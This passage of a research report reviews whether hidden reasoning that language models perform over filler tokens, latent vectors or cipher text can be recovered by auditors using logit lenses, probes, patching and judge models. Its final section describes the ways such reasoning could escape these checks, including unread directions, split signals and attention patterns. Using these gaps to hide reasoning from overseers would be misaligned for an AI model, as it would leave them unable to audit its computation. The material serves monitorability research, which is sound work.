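| 9 | uranium | 4.0 | Element 92, next to neptunium |
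| 10 | . | 3.7 | The filler itself |

Each combination of layer and position can add at most 1 to a score, so the character for boron must have stood out in at least 38 combinations. The two highest-ranked numerals are 93 and 5, so this example would count as a success even without a judge. Californium is element 98 and 5 + 93 = 98, so "Californ" may be on the list because the model represented the sum partly as an element. Uranium is also on the list, apparently just because it is close to neptunium, and "Californ" may instead be there for a similar reason.

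The subtraction in the second stage helps but is not essential. With ten dots as filler, Sonnet recovered both atomic numbers in 82.4% of cases with the subtraction and 73.8% without it. With counting filler, the subtraction can do harm, because it suppresses the digits that appear in every question's filler even when they are also part of the calculation. The subtraction also requires a batch of similar questions with the filler in the same place. An auditor with a single suspicious transcript would have to construct that batch or work from the raw readings.

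### How much the pipeline recovers

The next table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the hidden value was among the top two candidates. For the sum of two facts, the top two candidates had to be the two atomic numbers.

| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Sum of two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
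| Sum of two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a looked-up name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a looked-up name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Recovery ranges from 35% to 85% without a judge and from 82% to 94% with the better judge. Counting only correct answers does not seem to inflate these rates much. With ten dots, Sonnet found both atomic numbers in 83.6% of the sums that DeepSeek V3 got wrong, a slightly higher share than in the sums it got right.

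When the pipeline ranked the wrong number first, that number was often still related to the problem. On the one-fact task, it was often the number given in the question or the final sum. On the equations, where the correct number was the middle variable, the wrong number was the next value in the chain 67% of the time and unrelated to the problem only 5% of the time.

For the equations, the figures in the table cover only the middle variable, and the other steps are harder to read. In the earlier example, the values were 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. Across all such problems, the third value (81 in the example) was among the top two numbers 82% of the time, the fourth (243) 61%, the final answer (164) 22%, and the second (102) 11%. Only two of the five values can be in the top two at once, and the second value was in the top ten 64% of the time. Still, some steps can be hard to read even in a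 model that has no reason to hide them.

### What the judge owes to context

Using Sonnet as the judge raised recovery on DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums from 35% to 82.4%. As a crude check for guessing, the judge was also given the token list from a different question. Its success fell to zero, so it was not relying on general expectations about the task.

Brauer and colleagues ran two finer checks to separate the numbers from the words around them. In one, they removed every token that was not a number. In the other, they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones between 1 and 100.

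| What Sonnet saw | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Correct numbers replaced | 39.2% | 28.2% |

Without the words, the judge did no better than taking the top two numbers. The improvement therefore comes from tokens such as "Np" and the character for boron, which help it pick the right numbers from the list. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects among candidates on the list and does not generate its own.

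That is true of much of the gain but not all of it. In the last row of the table, random numbers replace the correct ones, and the judge still names both correct numbers for 39% of DeepSeek V3's questions, presumably because it learned the periodic table in training. The random numbers may also have lowered its score, so it might do better if the correct numbers were simply left out. The element names are in the activations, so using them is legitimate. But the 82% partly measures how easily the judge can turn element names into atomic numbers, and it might not carry over to more obscure facts. The judge adds almost nothing on the equations, where the variable names are nonsense and there is nothing to look up.

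On the letter task, telling the judge that the hidden concept was a city also raised its success by up to 11 points for Sonnet and 13 for Haiku.

### Which models and tasks this covers

Each of the four tasks has an intermediate result with a short name, such as a number, an element or a city. On the one-fact task, Brauer and colleagues also left out facts that the model did not reliably know. No single token stands for a plan or an intention to deceive, though they suggest that a capable judge might infer either from related words. The lens also detects only what aligns with the output matrix. The researchers limit their claims about monitorability to these conditions, in which the models had no incentive to conceal anything.

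They examined two models in depth and a third, Kimi K2.5, on one task. Kimi K2.5 is the most relevant to training, because Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason in writing. When that written reasoning was suppressed, both atomic numbers were among the top two numbers in 80.6% of correct answers without a judge, compared with 74.1% for Kimi K2. This kind of training does not seem to have made the hidden numbers harder to read, but it also gave the model no incentive to hide them.

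In an earlier experiment with a similar method, Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its CoT in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The logit lens still showed the English words, most clearly around layer 58, and a small language model then turned those words into readable paragraphs. Fang and Marks warn that the English may have survived partly because their light form of fine-tuning preserved most of the original model's internal structure. Reinforcement learning might produce codes that correspond less closely to English.

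### A less tidy picture in Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-235B and found no single position that held the useful signal. The model had to count the variables in a snippet of code, with 100 filler tokens after the question. Filler made of animal names raised accuracy substantially and Fibonacci numbers only a little, so the researchers investigated what the animal names contributed.

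They ran the model with Fibonacci filler but replaced the residual stream over the whole filler span, at one layer at a time, with the residual stream from a run with animal names. They then calculated how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

| Layer replaced | Difference recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 111% |
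| 30 | 114% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |
| 80 | −7% |
| 90 | −6% |

Patching a single position recovered nothing meaningful. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is spread across the filler tokens and starts in early layers.

The figure for layer 0 calls for some caution because each vector there reflects little more than the token at its position. Replacing the whole span at that layer is almost the same as typing in the animal names, so it was bound to recover nearly all of the gain and is not evidence of work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues note that early activations may steer later computation without containing its results. The decline between layers 30 and 70 is more informative. It suggests that by about layer 70 the rest of the model has already received the information it uses from the filler, so replacing activations after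 that point has little effect.

The result for single positions is similarly hard to interpret, because a single animal name in a row of Fibonacci numbers would probably not help much either. According to *PatchLens*, an unchanged output means that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other possible explanations: the copied value may not fit its new context, several circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a combination of directions that one vector does not capture. It recommends combining patching with other interventions, such as removing a component to see whether the behaviour disappears.

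The two groups also tested different things. Brauer and colleagues kept the filler the same and changed the question, so any effect had to come from information about the question. Baherwani and colleagues changed the filler, so their patching can show how animal names differ from Fibonacci numbers, but it cannot isolate what the filler positions hold about a particular piece of code.

Baherwani and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the filler span and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the correct count, where chance was 20%. With animal names as filler, accuracy rose from 20.0% at layer 0 to 59.3% at layer 15 and 70.0% at layer 75. With Fibonacci numbers it was 54.7% at layer 75, and with no filler it was 56.0%. The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 150 problems, which would imply a standard error of about four points. The advantage of animal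 names at layer 75 is therefore probably real, but the difference between Fibonacci numbers and no filler could easily be noise. Probes on single positions found no meaningful signal.

The order of the filler mattered too. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the gain, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. So the early positions seem to matter more than the later ones.

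### Repeated or divided up?

The results from Qwen3-235B fit two different ways of spreading a signal across a hundred positions. The signal might be repeated, with a faint copy of the count at every position. Suppose each copy has a strength of 1 and independent random noise of 5. A probe on one position would barely beat chance, but averaging 100 positions divides the noise by √100 = 10, leaving an easily readable signal of 1 against noise of 0.5. Or the signal might be divided, with different positions holding different parts of the result. A probe on the average could also succeed in this case, as long as the parts remain distinguishable after averaging.

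DeepSeek V3 looks more like the first. The first atomic number can be read from a single layer and position in 79% of correct answers, and it is readable at about a dozen positions. When Brauer and colleagues raised their threshold from 15% to 20% or 30%, fewer positions qualified and the transplants recovered less of the effect, so the weaker copies seem to matter too. The computation is spread out in that sense, but this wouldn't trouble an auditor, because the numbers are still clearly readable at individual places.

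Repetition makes the auditor's job easier because the pipeline adds up evidence from every layer and filler position. To hide its intermediate results, a model would have to keep them from showing up even in the pooled readings. Neither group found a model doing that. Qwen3-235B is the less certain case, because Baherwani and colleagues did not report a logit-lens reading of its filler, with or without pooling, and variable counting may not have an intermediate value that a logit lens could identify.

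## What happens when a model is trained to reason over filler tokens?

Training a model to reason over filler tokens could change both how much it gains from them and whether anyone can read the intermediate results at those positions. Small transformers learn to compute over filler if their training also includes worked solutions, but reinforcement learning on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, produced no lasting gain from filler. Researchers have read a good deal of the hidden reasoning in models that did learn to work without readable text. But those models had also learned to write the same kind of steps in words or numbers, which may be why they stayed readable.

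### A puzzle that suits filler

The clearest success comes from *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, in which Pfau and his colleagues trained transformers from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of digit strings, and the model has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, counting 10 as 0, 11 as 1 and so on. For example:

A = 15, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13

The first digits of B, C and D add up to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, and their second digits add up to 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Both count as 0, so the answer is "True".

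A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. A transformer can use one dot for each pair. In one layer, the dot attends to its two strings and adds them. In the next layer, it searches the list for a third string that cancels the sum. The position that produces the answer then only checks whether any dot found a match. The transformer can process all the pairs in parallel, so this method needs many dots but very few layers.

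Pfau and his colleagues trained a Llama model with four layers and 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the model trained with dots got 100% right. A model trained without dots got 66%, which the researchers describe as near random, even though it made five times as many passes through its training data. On lists of six, both versions solved the puzzle. Filler therefore helped only when the puzzle was too big for the network to solve in one step.

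The researchers also tested whether the dots held useful results. They took a model trained on lists of 14 strings with 184 dots, froze everything except the last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, or about 110. An efficient method would need about that many, since 14 strings make 91 pairs. As a control, they repeated the procedure on a version of the puzzle easy enough to solve without filler, and the model reached 100% accuracy with only 2% of the dots.

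### Dots alone were not enough

Half of the training examples for the successful models had the pair sums written out in place of the dots (for the list above, A and B make 80, A and C make 37, and so on). When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, using lists of 14, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without filler.

When the sums are written out, the model has a correct token to learn from for every pair, but with dots the only informative target is the final "True" or "False". A sum computed at a dot is useful only if later layers can already find its match, and those layers can't learn to find matches until the sums are there. Early in training, a small improvement in one part may therefore improve the answer little or not at all.

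The written solutions also had to consist of steps that can be done in parallel. The researchers tried training on serial solutions, which check the first digits of a triple and move on to the next digit only if the first ones cancel. Each step depends on the previous result, so a model can't use the dots to do the steps in parallel. In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of dots and serial solutions gained nothing from filler. The ninth scored over 95% with filler, but it still scored 93.0% with only a tenth of the dots, so it barely used them. This matters for larger models because people usually reason serially when they write. Pfau and his colleagues expected large models to start using filler if ordinary text contained enough parallel problems and solutions to learn from.

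Models can also practice with filler tokens during pretraining. *Think before you speak* (2023) describes inserting a special pause token at random places in the pretraining text. Training skips predictions where the next token is a pause, so the model learns to continue the text after pauses but not to produce them. It therefore learns from a huge number of ordinary words instead of a single final answer. According to Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, pretraining this way improved results on a variety of tasks, especially when fine-tuning also used pauses. Baherwani and colleagues add that standard models given pause tokens only at test time do not get this benefit.

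### Reinforcement learning on a large model

Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen filler use in Qwen3-235B, which had gained from filler in only a narrow range of settings. They used reinforcement learning on four-digit multiplication and multi-step arithmetic. The model wrote filler of its own choice and then an answer, which earned a reward R of 1 if it was exactly right and 0 otherwise. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and training weighted each attempt by

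A = (R − R̄) / R̄

where R̄ is the average reward over the 32 attempts (the real formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator). If four attempts succeed, R̄ is 0.125, so each success gets a weight of 7 and each failure −1. If 28 succeed, each success gets only 0.14. Training therefore learns most from rare successes on hard problems. The weights applied only to the answer tokens. Still, the answer depends on the activations at the filler positions, so training could improve those activations indirectly.

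On multiplication, the model settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet ("alpha bravo charlie") as filler after about 30 training steps. On arithmetic, its choice of filler was still shifting late in training. Its accuracy on multiplication without any filler also rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, with no solved examples in the prompt.

But filler did not help the trained model. On 10,000 multiplication problems, it scored 73.62% with random numbers supplied as filler, 73.30% when it wrote its own random numbers, and 73.19% with no filler. These differences are well within what chance would produce, and a sample this large would probably have revealed a two-point gain. The model's preferences also did not reliably predict which filler would help. NATO words had raised the original model's multiplication score by 2.9 points, but they lowered the trained model's score by 1.7.

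The limited benefit during training appeared mainly in pass@8, the share of problems where at least one of eight attempts is right. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets the model explore several candidate answers internally, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this and that more varied outputs would be enough to produce the same pattern.

Supervised fine-tuning also failed to teach a model to use filler. Baherwani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 generate filler followed by answers to arithmetic problems, then trained Qwen3-235B to imitate it. They tried both counting and dots as filler, and trained on either the whole output or the answer alone. Qwen's accuracy improved in every setup, but it improved just as much without filler. They say this is to be expected, because whatever Opus 4.5 computes over the filler is in its activations, not in the text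 it outputs, such as a count from 1 to 100.

These results are only weak evidence that large models can't learn to use filler. They come from one model on two kinds of calculation, and the reward was as sparse as in the failed 3SUM runs. The reward also didn't specifically favor using the filler, since the model could earn the same reward by getting better at multiplying when it produced the answer. The researchers didn't report whether training had made the activations at the filler positions easier or harder to read.

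### Taking the written steps away in stages

If a model needs written steps to learn from, a trainer can start with them and gradually remove them. This is called internalising the chain of thought. Deng, Choi and Shieber did this with language models in 2024, removing steps during fine-tuning until none remained. Baherwani and colleagues report that a model trained this way scored over 50% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with no visible reasoning.

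Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a version of this works on the parity problem. The input is a list of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The model isn't told which k. If k is 16, a model that has found 15 of them can still only guess, because the last one could flip the sign. Finding more of the right numbers therefore doesn't improve the model's answer until it has all of them. Kim and Suzuki had earlier proved that gradient-based training on final answers alone can fail completely with a practical amount of data.

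Written steps solve this by splitting the product into pairs. For 16 numbers, the model first writes eight products of two numbers, then multiplies those in pairs to get four, then two, then the answer. Each multiplication involves only two values, so it is much easier to learn.

Huang and colleagues start with all these steps visible. When k is 16, they then replace the first eight with zeros, then the next four, then the next two, so the model has to produce only the answer. The zeros are filler tokens because they are the same for every question. At each stage, one more layer learns to do the multiplications that the text no longer shows. Training takes log₂ k stages, or four in this case, and the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with n. In an experiment with 30 inputs and k = 16, the loss jumped each time the researchers removed a set of steps, then quickly fell again. The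 final four-layer model got 100% right.

The proof also establishes that the hidden state at each padded position closely approximates the product that used to be written there, so an auditor who knew the original format would know where to look for each intermediate result. However, Huang and colleagues built this order into the network by fixing in advance which layer could update which positions, restricting attention to lower levels of the calculation, and rounding the attention weights to whole numbers. Ordinary training does not impose these constraints, so the theorem doesn't show whether a normal language model would keep its results in such predictable positions.

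### Feeding the model's own vectors back in

A dot gives the model the same input whatever it has computed so far. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this restriction with a method called Coconut. Instead of turning the final-layer vector into a word, the model uses that vector directly as its next input. These vectors, which the paper calls continuous thoughts, differ from question to question, so they are not filler. They can carry results from one pass to the next, which makes longer serial reasoning possible than with dots, but the text still shows just as little of that reasoning.

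Coconut also starts by training the model to reason in words. Each later stage replaces one more written step with continuous thoughts. Training optimizes these vectors only to help predict the rest of the reasoning and the answer, not to reproduce the missing words, so Hao and colleagues suggest that the model could find better representations than language.

A related method, CODI, trains one model to answer both with written steps and with latent vectors, and pushes the hidden states in the two modes to match just before the answer. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compares models trained with each method to ordinary ones. The table shows the models' accuracy on GSM8k-Aug, a set of arithmetic word problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about categories.

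| Base model and task | Answer at once | Written CoT | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, word problems | 16.8% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, word problems | 30.1% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, logic puzzles | 76.0% | 74.2% | 98.0% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, logic puzzles | 87.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 99.0% |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the models rarely needed any of their latent reasoning to reach the same answer on the logic puzzles, even though these look like the best case for it and Hao and colleagues had argued that Coconut solves them by exploring several paths at once. They then trained models that could answer in all three ways, so that every mode benefited from the same data. In these models, latent reasoning did no better than answering immediately for Coconut, and the difference for CODI was at most 0.4 percentage points. The advantage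 in the table seems to come mostly from training on worked solutions, much as Qwen3-235B got better at multiplication without needing its filler.

The models did use their latent vectors on the word problems. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found a similar but modest benefit in a CODI model. Using the same weights in each mode, the model scored 36.7% when answering immediately, 41.6% with latent vectors and 42.1% with written steps.

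### Reading a model trained on dots

The study closest to this report's question is *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by the independent researcher Bharadwaj (2024). Bharadwaj trained the same kind of 34-million-parameter model on 3SUM and applied a logit lens to its four layers. Each list contained seven three-digit strings, and there were 10 million training examples and 2,000 test examples.

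In the first two layers, the top tokens were mostly numbers from the input and from intermediate calculations. Dots began to appear in the third layer and dominated the fourth, where the numbers often ranked second. Bharadwaj concluded that the model does its reasoning in the early layers and then overwrites it with the filler it has to output.

He also tried to recover the full reasoning. Whenever the model's top choice was a dot, his program instead fed in the highest-ranked token that was not a dot as the next input. The final answers were right much more often than when he used random tokens.

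The result seems encouraging for auditors, but the training data make it hard to interpret. Half of the examples contained written steps and half contained filler, so the model had to learn to write the steps as tokens, and it used the same weights and output matrix for both kinds of example. The simplest solution may be to do the same calculation each time and change it only in the last layer or two when the output should be a dot. A logit lens would then show the steps in vocabulary form because the model had learned to write them, and a model that was never trained on written steps might store them differently.

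The mixture could even make steps visible that the model does not use. Suppose nothing in the question indicates which format will follow. At the first position after the question, the model's best prediction is then about 50% for a dot and 50% for the first written token. That token would rank first or second even if the model did not use the dots for any computation.

There are three further reasons for doubt:

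- The written steps were the serial kind, which Pfau and his colleagues found did not teach models to use filler.
- Lists of seven are barely longer than the lists of six that a similar model solved without filler, so this model may not have needed the dots either.
- Most tokens in these written steps are copied from the question. For the first triple in the example above, the solution lists A, B and C, copies 15, 75 and 22, and adds only one calculated digit, 2. Finding numbers in the early layers may therefore mean only that the model has copied its input.

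Once the recovery program feeds the first recovered token back in, the model stops working over dots and continues a written solution, as it practised doing on half of its training data. The correct answers show that the model can still reason in writing, but not that it computed the same steps while producing filler.

### Reading latent vectors

The evidence from continuous reasoning is stronger, because researchers checked that the model needed the vectors they were reading. Cywinski and colleagues used word problems with two intermediate values. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more people, and then each member recruits 2. The model has to calculate 8, then 16, then 24. The logit lens showed the 8 in the third latent vector and the 16 in the fifth.

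They then replaced these vectors with averages taken from other problems. Accuracy did not change when the other problems had the same intermediate value, but it fell when the value was different, and the model then gave the answer implied by the new value much more often than after a random replacement. They also blurred the numbers in the question so that the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, so the model seems to have been using mostly the values themselves.

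Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for whole solutions by taking the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent vector and searching them for the expected steps in order. In one problem, the task is to find how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the Coconut model based on GPT-2, the top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, the results of the three steps.

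When the search could take numbers directly from the question, it found a complete solution in 93% of that model's correct answers and 65–71% of the other three models'. When it couldn't, the rates fell to 65% for the GPT-2 Coconut model and 8–17% for the others, which mostly stored results but not the numbers used to compute them. The search found solutions to unrelated problems only 2–8% of the time, so false matches were uncommon.

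An auditor would not normally know the solution in advance, so the researchers built a second method that proposes possible steps from the lens readings and tests each one by changing a number in the question. If the step is real, its result should change accordingly. On 460 suitable problems, this method recovered a full solution for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. The recovery rate was up to 49 percentage points lower for the Coconut model based on Llama. That model may have relied less on its latent vectors, since they raised its accuracy on word problems by only about six percentage points over answering immediately.

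Longer chains may be harder to read. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tested a CODI model on sequential calculations with polynomials, using a logit lens, probes and patching. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the study found intermediate states in tasks with fewer than three hops.

### Reading a model trained to write in cipher

Fang and Marks used a far larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for the ROT-13 experiment in which a logit lens recovered the English reasoning. ROT-13 is a cipher that turns "Albany" into "Nyonal". They collected the model's English reasoning on a wide range of user prompts, converted it to ROT-13, and fine-tuned the model on 85,500 of these examples for two epochs.

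The researchers tested the model on 50 multi-step questions. In one, the model has to name the capital of the first American female astronaut's home state, which means identifying Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. Its enciphered reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling mistakes.

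At each word of the cipher text, the researchers took the top token from the logit lens and dropped repeats. For a question about the president in 1905, the readings from layer 58 included "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote the fragments as prose, and a 70-billion-parameter one scored the prose from 0 to 10 for similarity to the real reasoning. Layer 58 scored far better than layer 40. Averaging several layers around layer 58 hardly raised the score, but dropping low-confidence tokens raised it a lot.

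Fang and Marks also built probes from the model's activations on plain-English names such as "Sally Ride". These probes responded when the cipher text was about the same person or state, most clearly around layer 20. Two methods therefore suggest that the model still represented its reasoning much as it had before it learned the cipher.

That is less surprising given how light the fine-tuning was. It also left the output matrix unchanged, so the logit lens translated activations into words the same way as before. The model could produce the right cipher text by thinking of the English word and converting it near the end, but a model that writes dots doesn't have to think of any particular word at each position. The study is therefore evidence that a model can learn a new output format and keep its old internal language, but weaker evidence that hidden reasoning over filler tokens will stay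 readable.

### Did learning to write the steps keep them readable?

Every model in these decoding studies had some training on readable reasoning. Half of the training examples for Bharadwaj's model included written steps, Coconut's training began with them, CODI was trained on them alongside its latent reasoning, and the cipher model had already learned to reason in English. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their results may be an artefact of this kind of training. Cywinski and colleagues likewise expect that models trained purely by reinforcement learning, with no written examples to imitate, could develop stranger representations that are harder to read with a logit lens.

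Training on written steps is the most reliable way known to teach a model to compute without writing the steps out, and it may also teach the model to store its results in a form that resembles words and numbers. If so, this training would make the model's activations somewhat readable without extra work by the developer. But pause-token pretraining and reinforcement learning on final answers do not need written versions of the hidden steps. None of the decoding studies above examined a model that had learned to use filler by either of these methods, and none gave a model any incentive to make its activations harder to read.

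## What could a logit lens miss, and could another method recover it?

If training made a model's intermediate results disappear from a logit lens, the activations would still have to contain them, because the model needs them to produce its answer. They could lie in directions that barely affect the logits the output matrix produces, in signals too weak to detect at any one position, in the attention pattern between positions, or in a form that matches no single word. Brauer and colleagues acknowledge most of these as limits of their own pipeline, and each needs a different remedy.

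### Directions the output matrix barely registers

Suppose a toy model has three tokens, with output rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and its residual vector at some dot is h = (0.5, 0.1, 4). Leaving out Norm, the logit lens gives scores of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.6, or probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. The third entry of every row is zero, so changing the 4 to −4 would give the same reading.

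Now suppose the model uses the sign of that third entry to record whether the first element's atomic number is above 50. The third entry accounts for most of the vector's length, but the lens doesn't show this fact at all. A linear probe with w = (0, 0, 1) recovers it, giving σ(4) = 98% when the entry is positive and σ(−4) = 2% when it is negative. Putting Norm back divides the whole vector by about 2.3, which pulls the lens probabilities closer together, to 41%, 34% and 25%. The size of the third entry then affects them slightly, but its sign still has no effect.

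Later layers can use a direction like this because they read the residual stream through their own weights, not the output matrix. For example, a multilayer perceptron could read the third entry and write a value based on it into the first.

A direction is harder to hide completely in a real model. DeepSeek V3 has about 129,000 output rows and only 7,168 entries in each vector, so almost any direction will change at least some of the scores, though a hidden one will usually change them only slightly. If it shifts every score by at most 0.01, it can raise a token's probability from 10% to about 10.2%, which would rarely change the ranking. In principle, an auditor could recover nearly everything in the normalised vector from the full list of scores. The information is lost mostly because people look only at the top few tokens.

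In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an activation has a readable form in Anthropic's Claude models. They used the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that assigns each token a direction at every layer. When they approximated activations with a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, the readable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. For vectors representing particular concepts, the median share was 6–7%.

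That leaves a lot of space the lens can't read, but the models seem to make little use of it for anything they can report. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item for another in its activations. Swapping along the readable part of the concept vectors put the new item among the model's five likeliest outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping along the other 93% or so, scaled to the same strength, did so in only 5%, and in none once they stopped the concept from re-entering the readable directions in later layers. With the readable part suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

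This is good news for auditors of ordinary models, but the task of naming a sport favours directions tied to words, and the models' training did not penalise readable reasoning.

### Traces spread thinly over many positions

Suppose that each of 100 dots holds +0.2 if some hidden fact is true and −0.2 if it is false, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign at a single dot gives the right answer 58% of the time. Averaging all 100 dots cuts the noise to 0.1, and the sign of the average is right about 98% of the time. Spreading a fact thinly is therefore not enough to hide it from an auditor who pools positions. The model would probably collect the fact in much the same way, because an attention head that gives equal weight to every dot computes this average.

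The calculation assumes that the noise is independent from dot to dot and that every dot stores the fact with the same sign. If the noise at any two dots has a correlation of 0.1, averaging reduces the noise only to 0.33, and the auditor is right 73% of the time. If half the dots store the fact with the opposite sign, the signal averages to zero. An auditor with labels could still learn the signs by fitting a probe with separate weights for each dot. But for one layer of DeepSeek V3 that probe would have about 717,000 weights, and with a few thousand labelled questions it could easily fit noise.

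Splitting a fact would make it harder to recover than spreading it would. One dot could hold +1 or −1 depending on some irrelevant detail of the question, and another could hold whichever sign makes their product +1 for true and −1 for false. Each dot would then look random on its own, and no average or linear probe could recover the fact, because the two values have to be multiplied. The model would also need further computation to undo the split, and gradient-based training has trouble learning long products of this kind from final answers alone, as the parity results showed. Training could therefore produce faint copies of a fact more easily than a split one.

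Brauer and colleagues' pipeline pools evidence across the filler, but it is not well suited to very faint traces because it keeps only the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position before adding anything up. A token that ranked fortieth at every dot would contribute nothing. An auditor could avoid this by averaging the vectors before applying the lens. In DeepSeek V3, the numbers that the pipeline missed were mostly present but outranked. When the top two numbers for a two-fact sum did not include both atomic numbers, the first atomic number was still on the list in 92.5% of cases and the second in 77.0%, with a median rank of three for the second.

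A multilayer perceptron can also spread information across many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. For example, one neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap conclude that such facts are distributed but still readable, which counts against the idea that spreading information out is enough to obscure it. However, training put no pressure on these models to hide the facts they learned.

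### Information carried by attention patterns

Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head as two separable circuits. The query-key circuit determines which positions the head reads from, and the output-value circuit determines what it copies from them. A logit lens can show only what the copying adds to the residual stream.

For example, in the 3SUM list above, B and C are 75 and 22, and their digit-by-digit sum is 97. A model that solves the puzzle with dots can hold 97 at one dot and then use attention to find the string that cancels it, D, or 13. Before that step, the dot's vector records 97 and D's vector records 13, but neither records that they cancel. The match first arises when the model multiplies a query from one position by a key from the other. An auditor who applied a lens to every position in the earlier layers would find both numbers but not the match.

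The match can affect the answer only if the head then writes something into the residual stream, so it must leave some trace there. But if the head only copies whatever it attends to, the lens will show 13 at the dot without showing why the model picked it over the other strings.

Brauer and colleagues have one result that might be a case of this. In their systems of equations, such as the one that begins with ab = 51, every later step depends on the starting value. Yet in the lens readings of the filler, that value was among the top two numbers for only 2% of the questions, and among the top ten for 51%. These readings fit two explanations. Later steps may take the number straight from the question through attention, so the model never needs to store it in the dots, or the model may finish using it before layer 30, where the pipeline starts reading.

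An auditor with the weights can record every attention pattern, but the patterns are hard to interpret. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for inspecting the attention heads of Claude Haiku 3.5. They point out that heads are harder to visualise than neurons because each one combines two circuits and acts across the whole text. Anthropic had earlier identified some heads that track the width of a line, and one of these had several distinct behaviours on a broad range of text. Another head suppressed attention between related things, such as a country and its own cities. A head's behaviour on one narrow task rarely matched its behaviour elsewhere, so an auditor who worked out a head's role on sums of atomic numbers could not safely assume it had the same role on other tasks.

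KV-cache transplants handle attention better because they copy keys as well as values. They would therefore capture information carried by how much later tokens attend to a dot.

### Content with no single word

In *the logit lens zoo*, the pseudonymous blogger mischief (2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into somewhat interpretable output, usually a distribution over tokens. Most lenses therefore have trouble with anything that takes more than one token to express.

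A city's name may take several tokens, so Brauer and colleagues counted a fragment as a match. They accepted fragments in English or Chinese because both of their models often produce Chinese words internally. A state such as "the second candidate looks better, but I haven't checked it" is harder to detect because it may leave no such fragments. Related words sometimes help identify such a state. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the Jacobian lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output.

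But a model can also use a property without any word for it appearing in the readings. The same researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, and asked it either to predict the word or to name the word's part of speech. It did both correctly, predicting "unacceptable" in the first case. No token for "adjective" appeared in the readings for the passage when the model was predicting the word, but "adjective" appeared at three positions when it had to name the part of speech. Results for the past tense were similar. The model must have represented the property both times to answer correctly, but a word for it appeared only when the task was to name it.

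This may be the most worrying of the four blind spots for hidden reasoning, because it can occur without the model being trained to conceal anything. If a model uses a property that nobody asks it to name, a logit lens may show no trace of that property.

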